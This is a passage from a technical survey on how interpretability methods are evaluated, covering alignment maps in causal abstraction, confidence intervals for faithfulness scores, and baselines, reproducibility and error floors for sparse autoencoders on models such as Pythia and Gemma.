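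The results for language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models contain a variable for the order of the names in the IOI task. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters can't do the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. Alignment accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

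One reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that the theorem only proves that a perfect map exists. The map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and amounts to extreme overfitting, so training might not find it, and it might not work on new inputs. In one of their tests, which asked whether the network stores a copy of the first input, the flexible map's accuracy stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was too small. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples, so overfitting to the training examples can't explain the success on random networks.

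Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This prevents the trivial result, and on the IOI task linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that some variables are stored in other ways. Researchers therefore risk missing those variables if they allow only linear maps, and finding variables that aren't there if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

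A compromise is to report the map's complexity as part of the result. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can learn the property by itself. They proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the probe's description, but none of these became the accepted solution. For interchange interventions, the change in required complexity over training seems to be useful evidence. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find.

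### Stating which changes the score covers

A faithfulness score is an average over the interventions the experimenter chose, and a different choice can give a very different score. Suppose we test the explanation "copy a" by setting b, with probability $p$, to its value on a random input. The explanation fails when a is 1, b is replaced, and the new value of b is 0, so its accuracy is $1 - p/4$. This is 97.5% if $p$ is 0.1, and 75% if $p$ is 1.

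This is why Asiaee defines Certified Interventional Fidelity over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one experiment, he simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing a layer of 512 units to 256 or fewer. He then replaced each remaining unit's value with its value on another image, with probability $p$, and checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. With $p$ at 0.5, the best simplified network agreed with the original 69% of the time. With $p$ at 0.1, the same network agreed 99% of the time, so its measured fidelity depended on the choice of $p$.

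The method also adds confidence intervals. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, the true average lies within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 13.6 percentage points. With 2,000 it is 3.

This formula isn't valid if researchers check the results along the way and stop when they like them. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. A simple version widens the margin at 2,000 tests from 3 points to 7. A better version accounts for how much the scores vary, and it narrowed the margin to about 0.5 points on GPT-2's IOI circuits. It needed 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875.

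Researchers also tend to test more often the kinds of intervention that have already caused failures. This finds problems faster but biases the average score. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to the interventions this oversamples, so the score still applies to the distribution specified at the start.

Intervals can also show when a ranking isn't justified. The IOI circuits had between 3 and 13 heads, but their recovery scores all lay between 95.9% and 97.2%. Two of the simplified digit networks had measured scores 3.3 points apart. The simple method's margin of 6.7 points is too wide to rank them, but the better method's margin of 1.6 points is narrow enough. The choice of score matters too, mainly when the interventions are severe. Three measures of disagreement gave indistinguishable results with $p$ at 0.2 or less, but at 0.5 one gave a fidelity of 67% and another 58%.

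As Asiaee points out, none of this establishes that the chosen score captures the right notion of mechanism. A researcher who tested "copy a" with the rotated coordinates could run a million interchange interventions and report a very narrow interval just below 100%. The interval would be valid for that distribution of interventions, which never changes b alone.

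## What a score is worth without a baseline

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless explanation would have scored. In some cases a worthless explanation scores 100%.

### Perfect scores that explain nothing

A dictionary built from a network's own coordinates can reconstruct its activations exactly. Each coordinate gets two latents, one for positive values and one for negative. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so its dictionary would have 4,608 latents, with about 2,304 active per token. Variance explained, loss recovered and compute recovered would all be 100%, but nobody would have learned anything about the model.

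A limit on L0 rules this out, but not a lookup table. Suppose every token in the test text gets its own latent, which points in the direction of that token's activation. L0 is then 1, and the reconstruction is still exact. This is the practical version of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent.

Description length is a fairer budget because it depends on both L0 and the size of the dictionary. To describe an activation, one has to specify which $k$ of the $m$ latents are active, and then give each one's strength using $b$ bits:

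$$\text{bits per token} = \log_2\binom{m}{k} + k\,b$$

At 8 bits per number, a raw Pythia-70M activation, which has 512 dimensions, takes 4,096 bits, and an SAE encoding with 100 of 16,384 latents active takes about 1,675. A lookup table for 500 million tokens needs only 29 bits to identify an entry, but the table also has to store 512 numbers for each entry.

Even with a matched budget, the dictionary with the higher score may not be the better one. The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* questions the common assumption that, at a given L0, the SAE with the lower error is better. We can test that assumption by comparing SAEs with simple alternatives and random baselines.

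### Clustering as a rival

K-means clustering sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group. It amounts to an SAE with one active latent of fixed strength. In a weekend experiment on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a researcher fitted about 4,000 and 16,000 clusters, matching the latent counts of the SAEs used for comparison. Clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, though better SAEs often explain more than 90%.

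In the first version of this result, clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. But this comparison mixed the two formulas for variance explained. The researcher had also forgotten to subtract the mean, though this barely mattered. After the correction, the researcher no longer counted the result as evidence for or against SAEs. In a quick replication on GPT-2, about 3,000 clusters explained 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%.

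Most of the clustering score probably comes from a single direction in the activations. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 82% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-70M, so recording one number per token could score about as well as clustering. If the activations were instead Gaussian and varied equally in all 512 dimensions, the 14 bits needed to name one of 16,384 clusters could capture at most 3.7% of the variance. A comparison on the variance outside that one direction would be more informative.

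### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so an SAE could in principle recover every direction. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

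When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

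In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Part of the reason is that, with these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the times a direction is present, so an SAE can score well while missing the rest. That can't explain the first version, where every direction was equally common. The likely reason there is that 20 well-chosen vectors out of 3,200 can approximate almost anything in 100 dimensions, even if none of them is a true direction.

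The true directions in this test were independent of each other, unlike the features of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents explained 89.7% of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 89.1%. Their average similarity to the true directions was 0.64 and 0.49 respectively, a large difference in recovery despite almost equal scores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result on the same benchmark for matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. These SAEs reconstruct well by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, without finding the directions themselves.

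An SAE can have the correct dictionary and an exact reconstruction and still get the latent values wrong, as *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out. Suppose a network uses three directions in a plane: east, north and north-east. If it activates east and north at strength 1 each, the sum is also north-east at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both descriptions are exact, but a sparsity rule picks the second, which is wrong. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* adds that the training objective can itself reward merging or splitting features, which unlimited data and perfect optimisation wouldn't fix.

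### Random dictionaries on real activations

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues tested how much worse an SAE gets when training isn't free to choose its directions. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
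- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. Besides variance explained, the table shows two other scores. Single-latent probing measures how accurately one latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing checks whether changing latent values can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the language of Paris. The editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

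| Version | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90 on the test in which a language model labels latents and predicts when they will be active.

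Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder, which comes closest on probing, does badly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but worse on probing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

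The raw scores also make the soft-frozen version look closer to the trained SAE than it is, because guessing gets 0.5 on probing rather than zero. Its score is 91% of the trained SAE's, but its advantage over chance is only 72% as large.

A worse problem is that the editing test barely separates a trained dictionary from a useless one on Llama-3-8B. One frozen decoder failed completely on that model, with 0% of the variance explained and a probing score of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. This is probably because an edit that does nothing leaves all the other facts alone, and so scores about half. The result supports the paper's criticism of the tests, but it doesn't suggest that random dictionaries are good.

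The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start would essentially never be close enough to a given feature for the latent to align with it fully. But a partial alignment of 0.6 could carry a lot of information. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, variance explained fell to 69.1%, but probing fell only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

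Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off single latents in Gemma-2-2B and measured the change in the model's predictions relative to the size of the change in the activation. Latents from a trained SAE had 2.1 times the effect of those from an untrained dictionary, but only about 1.2 times the effect of those from a soft-frozen one. In a closely matched comparison, the ratio was 1.36 with a soft-freezing limit of 0.9 and 1.11 with a limit of 0.8, the latter not clearly different from 1. The apparent value of training therefore depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen. Noël's SAEs trained on only 12 million tokens, so longer training might widen the gap.

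Shi and colleagues point out that frozen dictionaries do clearly worse on one kind of test, which measures whether a few latent edits can control the model's behaviour on a specific task, such as choosing the right name in the IOI task. Such tests are narrower than a general benchmark, but the task itself determines the right answer.

A baseline can be built from the model's weights instead of at random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary without training by reading 16,000 concepts from the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into logits. On a probing test, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's advantage over chance. If an SAE can't beat this dictionary on probing, its probing score isn't a reason to train it, though it may still be useful for something else.

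### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with randomised weights. Some copies were fully randomised, while others kept the trained token embeddings and unembedding matrix. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

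In many settings, SAEs on the random transformers and SAEs on the trained ones had similar variance explained and label scores. The gap in label scores was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. The noise control scored near chance, so the label test does measure something. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a latent in one of these SAEs that is active on "Tuesday" can correctly describe the network's activations. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random transformers tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The label score gives full credit to both kinds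 of latent.

A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says some interpretability researchers replied that the result was valid but came partly from how the labels were generated. The commenter also wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Both points seem right, but neither makes a high label score evidence that the model has learned something.

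A more demanding test does separate trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study that used SAE latents from transformers trained on chess moves to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained model and 0.01 on a random one, while simple supervised classifiers scored 0.98. This test still needed a control, because SAEs scored 0.52 at layer 1, where the model has little information about the board, simply because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

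### How far the scores repeat

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the tests in SAEBench by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation came from the test. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
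|---|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label prediction | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Single-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues found a difference of 0.029 between their trained SAE and their best baseline on the five-dataset probing test, which would be too small to detect from single runs. Averaging over three seeds helps, but the test is so noisy that failing to find a gap is weak evidence that there is none.

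The last two tests in the table did worst overall. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether ablating the latents for gender removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. Chanin tested SAEs throughout training and found that both scores fell as training went on when the tests ablated 500 latents. On synthetic data, SCR scores with many ablated latents were also negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. He recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

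Chanin then trained four slightly different variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, a comparison similar to those in many papers. Only 7 of 34 metrics, including all four core reconstruction metrics, distinguished the variants with any confidence. On many of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Fidelity metrics are more repeatable than almost any other metric in SAEBench, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The synthetic SAEs that explained 71% of the variance but missed most of the true directions would probably score about the same every time.

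Repeating a test also can't reveal a bias built into its procedure. Noël found one in the common practice of measuring a latent's effect at the token where it is most active, which means the measuring point can differ between SAEs. Across six SAEs trained from the same starting weights, the most active token was the same for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B. Disagreement between the SAEs about individual latents made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each SAE was measured at its own tokens, but fell to about zero when all were measured at the same tokens.

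### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Researchers often compare dictionaries from different seeds by matching latents with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, the same threshold Delisle and Tan used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter count, which includes a pair of latents only if one-to-one matchings of the encoders and of the decoders both pair them, with both similarities above 0.7.

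*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs that reconstruct well can still differ between seeds. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), five kinds of SAE on the image model DINOv2 explained 93% to 96% of the variance with about 32 active latents, but one measure of agreement between seeds ranged from 0.67 to 0.88.

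Several papers from 2026 found that reconstruction levels off long before dictionaries trained from different seeds start to agree. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) found that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at an average similarity of 0.73. Random dictionaries of the same size would score about 0.30, because with enough latents some will point in similar directions by chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases where reconstruction appeared to have converged while similarity was within 1.5% of the chance level.

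More data helps too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. But only 2% of their latents strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off would therefore produce a faithful SAE whose latents probably wouldn't appear in another run.

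### What disagreement between seeds means for fidelity

If two dictionaries produce the same reconstruction, every splicing metric gives them the same score, however different their latents are. Disagreement between seeds is therefore evidence that a high fidelity score doesn't single out one dictionary, not that fidelity is low. For example, if a high-scoring SAE has a latent for legal language, its score can't support the claim that the model has a feature for legal language.

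It also matters why runs disagree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, given enough data, two runs will learn the same dictionary if they share an objective, their samples represent the same population, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique except for the order of the latents. If training hasn't yet found the best solution, more training should reduce the disagreement, as it did for Liu. If many dictionaries are equally good, the one a run learns will always depend on the seed.

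The disagreement may also be less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents accounted for most of the performance in reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and individually had little effect. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same parts of the activation space in each run, so the runs differed mainly in how they divided up those parts. The latents tied to a single dominant direction are an exception, since Delisle and Tan found them unstable but apparently very important.

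A conclusion can also be more reproducible than the latents behind it. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve physics equations. Latents from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how causal effects were localised remained stable across retrainings of the networks themselves.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. Two frozen decoders with the same random start agree perfectly, though neither has learned any directions. In a subtler case, Liu found that restarting dead latents during training briefly raised agreement to 0.888 before it fell below the level of ordinary training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction. That seems sensible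 if papers also report the consistency expected by chance.

### Which controls to run

Each control below catches a specific failure:

| Control | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| State L0 and dictionary size | The dictionary copies the activation or works as a lookup table |
| Score k-means, or one number per token, on the same data | A few dominant directions produce most of the variance explained |
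| Train SAEs on synthetic data with known features | The SAE design reconstructs well without finding the right directions |
| Train frozen versions of the SAE, and state how tightly they are frozen | The score hardly depends on the directions that training chose |
| Score a dictionary that does nothing | The test gives high marks for having no effect |
| Train an SAE on a randomised copy of the network | Labels reflect the input text and not what the network learned |
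| Repeat the test, and train several seeds per variant | Noise decides which SAE wins |
| Measure ablations at the same tokens for every SAE | Each dictionary chooses its own measuring point |
| Match latents across seeds and compare with random dictionaries | A latent exists in one run only, or matches by chance |

The first two controls and the do-nothing dictionary need the least compute, and there is little excuse for leaving them out. Frozen baselines need more. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE, so training all three baselines as well quadruples the compute. They recommend reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving an SAE a single pass or fail. Their results show why, since the soft-frozen SAE was clearly behind on variance explained but slightly ahead on causal editing.

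## How the metric changes the picture of progress

Suppose researchers keep improving the SAE at one place in one model, and each version does half as much damage as the last. The table extends the running example to dictionaries both worse and better than A, B and C, using the same zero-ablation baseline and the published Chinchilla constants.

| Dictionary | Delta loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
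|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions before A | 0.80 | 92.7% | 0.02% |
| One version before A | 0.40 | 96.4% | 0.5% |
| A | 0.20 | 98.2% | 4% |
| B | 0.10 | 99.1% | 16% |
| C | 0.05 | 99.5% | 38% |
| One version after C | 0.025 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Two versions after C | 0.0125 | 99.9% | 77% |

All three metrics rank the dictionaries in the same order, because both percentages are calculated from the delta loss, but the size of the gaps between the dictionaries depends on the metric. Going from A to C raises loss recovered from 98.2% to 99.5% and compute recovered from 4% to 38%. Most of the progress therefore came before A if judged by loss recovered, but after A if judged by compute recovered.

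It isn't obvious which of these is the true pace of progress. A logarithmic plot of delta loss shows equal steps, which is fair if each halving is about as hard as the last, but nobody knows whether it is. Anyone who says that SAEs have stalled, or that they are taking off, should check whether the claim still holds on a different scale.

### When the ranking changes too

Delta loss, loss recovered and compute recovered rank methods the same way when comparing single scores at one site, in one model, on the same text, but their averages can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has delta losses of 0.05 and 0.40 nats on two training runs, and a rival has 0.20 on both. The rival has the lower average delta loss (0.20 against 0.225) and therefore the higher average loss recovered. But the first method's average compute recovered is 19%, against 4% for the rival.

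Compute recovered can also fall when the model improves, even if loss recovered doesn't change. If a developer lowers the loss of the running example's model from 2.0 to 1.9, and the SAE still adds 0.1 nats, loss recovered stays at 99.1% while compute recovered falls from 16% to 8%. Better models may also be harder to describe. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same squared error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Interpretability researchers could therefore improve their methods every year and still have lower compute recovered on the newest models.

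Variance explained isn't computed from the loss, so it can reverse a ranking even within one model. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal when they replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. Much of the information in the residual stream at a later layer was already present at an earlier one, so separately trained SAEs learn it several times. Poduval and colleagues fitted a linear map to predict each chosen layer's activation from that of the previous one. They trained each later SAE only on what the map missed, then added the prediction back to get the full reconstruction.

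The new SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on L0, while standard SAEs explained 82% to 90%. Yet the new SAEs gave a lower cross-entropy loss at all four L0 settings when every SAE received the original model's activations. With 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

In an ordinary run, each SAE receives activations that the earlier splices have already altered. In that test, the standard SAEs did better with very few active latents, and the new ones did better only at 160 and 320. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because its reconstruction of the last layer uses latents from all four layers, through dense matrices that L0 doesn't count.

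### Fitted floors

A curve can also flatten because the error is approaching a limit. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted the fraction of variance unexplained as a function of the dictionary size $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

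The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the FVU. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an FVU of 28% for a million latents and 23% for 16 million, and the floor is 18%. Each doubling of $k$ lowers the floor by only about 6% of its value. The formula only applies when $k$ is far below the number of dimensions.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the result as

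$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This puts the FVU at 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 22% for one with a million, about the largest in the collection. Reaching 20% would take around 16 million latents, and no width would get below 18.6%.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a floor of 18.9% for GPT-4 at 60 active latents, which is very close. The match may well be a coincidence, since the models, the SAE designs and the preprocessing of the activations all differ.

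### Linear and nonlinear error

What does the unexplained part consist of? Engels and colleagues split it by fitting the best linear prediction of an SAE's error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The predictable part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and the remainder $r$ is the nonlinear error. If an SAE lacks a latent for some direction, it leaves out the activation's component along that direction, and that component is a linear function of $x$. So missing latents should show up mostly as linear error.

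The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little. The curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so if the curve is right, some linear error would remain even in very wide dictionaries.

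Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the latents for the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These results are evidence of a difference between the two kinds of error, but not of a large one.

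The error's effect on the model's predictions matters more for choosing a metric. Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, leaving only the other part, and measured how much of the delta loss disappeared. Each part accounted for the delta loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps accounted for slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore also worsens the model's predictions.

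The nonlinear error might come from the SAE rather than the model, since an SAE's encoder is itself nonlinear and can choose the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from an SAE's own output. When they added noise to the reconstructions of these activations, the estimated nonlinear error rose with it (a correlation of 0.90). Noise in the activations themselves mostly affected the other estimate. But a version of the test built from random directions didn't work as expected, so the source of the nonlinear error isn't settled.

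To test whether the encoder was to blame, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and used a slower search algorithm to choose the latent values. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs on the parts of the model that feed into the layer helped more. Each could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, but most of it remained unexplained.

### What a fitted floor can and cannot prove

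A fitted floor supports the fairly narrow prediction that researchers will gain little from further widening the same kind of SAE at the same layer and L0, on the same text. That's useful to know before using a lot of compute to train a wider dictionary.

The fitted floor on the error doesn't prove that part of the activation is beyond explanation. An extremely wide dictionary would become a lookup table, and its error would have to fall below that floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, whose contribution to the error falls so slowly with dictionary width that it looks constant over any range we can measure.

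The 18.6% figure for Gemma is also an extrapolation. It comes from dictionaries whose FVU was 22% or higher, and another formula could fit those points but level off at a different value. Zaher and colleagues point out that the training budgets of the Gemma Scope SAEs varied with their width, so the curve mixes the effects of width and training.

This is a floor for variance explained. For a single SAE design, delta loss follows a power law in squared error, so a floor in one would imply a floor in the other. But Karvonen's short fine-tuning on the model's output cut delta loss by 20% to 50% without a wider dictionary. A researcher who looked only at variance explained could conclude that SAEs had stopped improving while the spliced model was still getting better.

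### Attempts to explain or lower the floor

Zaher and colleagues attribute the error to the shape of the activations. If the activations at a layer lie on a curved surface, a combination of a few fixed directions can only approximate it with flat pieces, and the error grows with the curvature. A surface with more dimensions also needs more latents to cover it, so widening the dictionary should reduce the error more slowly.

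The study examined 844 sparse autoencoders from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a floor. In each model, the layers with higher curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. This is weak evidence by itself, because three layers would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

The better evidence comes from 150 artificial surfaces on which Zaher and colleagues could vary the number of dimensions and the curvature separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and the number of dimensions for 23%. SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly. Zaher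 and colleagues note that the remaining error is that of a finite dictionary, and that they haven't shown it would persist at infinite width.

A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion about noise better. Suppose some of the variation in an activation spreads evenly over $D$ perpendicular directions, and the SAE has one latent for each and keeps the $K$ largest. The share of this variation that it captures is at most about

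$$\frac{K\ln D}{D}$$

For 60 active latents and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that is roughly 14%. Real dictionaries can do better because they have many more latents than dimensions. The theorem therefore shows why dense variation is hard to capture with a sparse code, but it doesn't predict the size of the floor.

The choice of text also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. A general SAE apparently misses many features of a specialised subject that a dictionary could have learned, so part of the apparent floor on error may only reflect latents being spread across many subjects.

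The bypass that Delisle and Tan used for the dominant direction greatly reduced the remaining error in only one model, so there's no sign yet that it removes the general error floor.

### Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench

Researchers usually claim that their new SAE designs reconstruct better at the same L0. With SAEBench, we can check how much that improvement carries over to other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents.

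With fewer than 100 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE came fifth on loss recovered, behind the BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But in the usual range of L0, it was best or close to best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, causal editing, single-latent probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

A plausible reason is that each of a Matryoshka SAE's nested subsets of latents must reconstruct the input on its own. The smallest subset can't rely on very specific latents, so a general one such as "starts with S" has to activate on every word that starts with S. This requirement lowers reconstruction accuracy somewhat but makes the latents more dependable.

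The benefit of wider dictionaries also depends on the metric. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and for labelling latents generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs other than Matryoshka. A lab that tracked loss recovered would therefore see steady progress from wider SAEs, even though they might be getting worse at representing each concept with one latent.

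Of Matryoshka's five wins, the one on absorption seems the most solid, because it tests the problem that the design should fix. Two others are on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the tests that Chanin later advised against. Causal editing is less noisy, but Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly frozen directions did about as well on it as fully trained ones. Matryoshka's lead also shrinks or disappears in smaller dictionaries, and its advantage on spurious correlation removal didn't appear in Pythia-160M.

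Even the ranking of SAEs by absorption has reversed without a change of metric, because the baseline was retrained. In the first release of SAEBench, the baseline ReLU SAEs seemed to suffer less from absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues retrained them with a better recipe, they had the most absorption of all. The earlier SAEs probably scored well because many of their latents were dead.

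### Parameter decomposition against transcoders

Unlike an SAE, which describes an activation, a transcoder describes the computation of an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input through a small number of active latents, so it can stand in for the MLP. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later MLPs.

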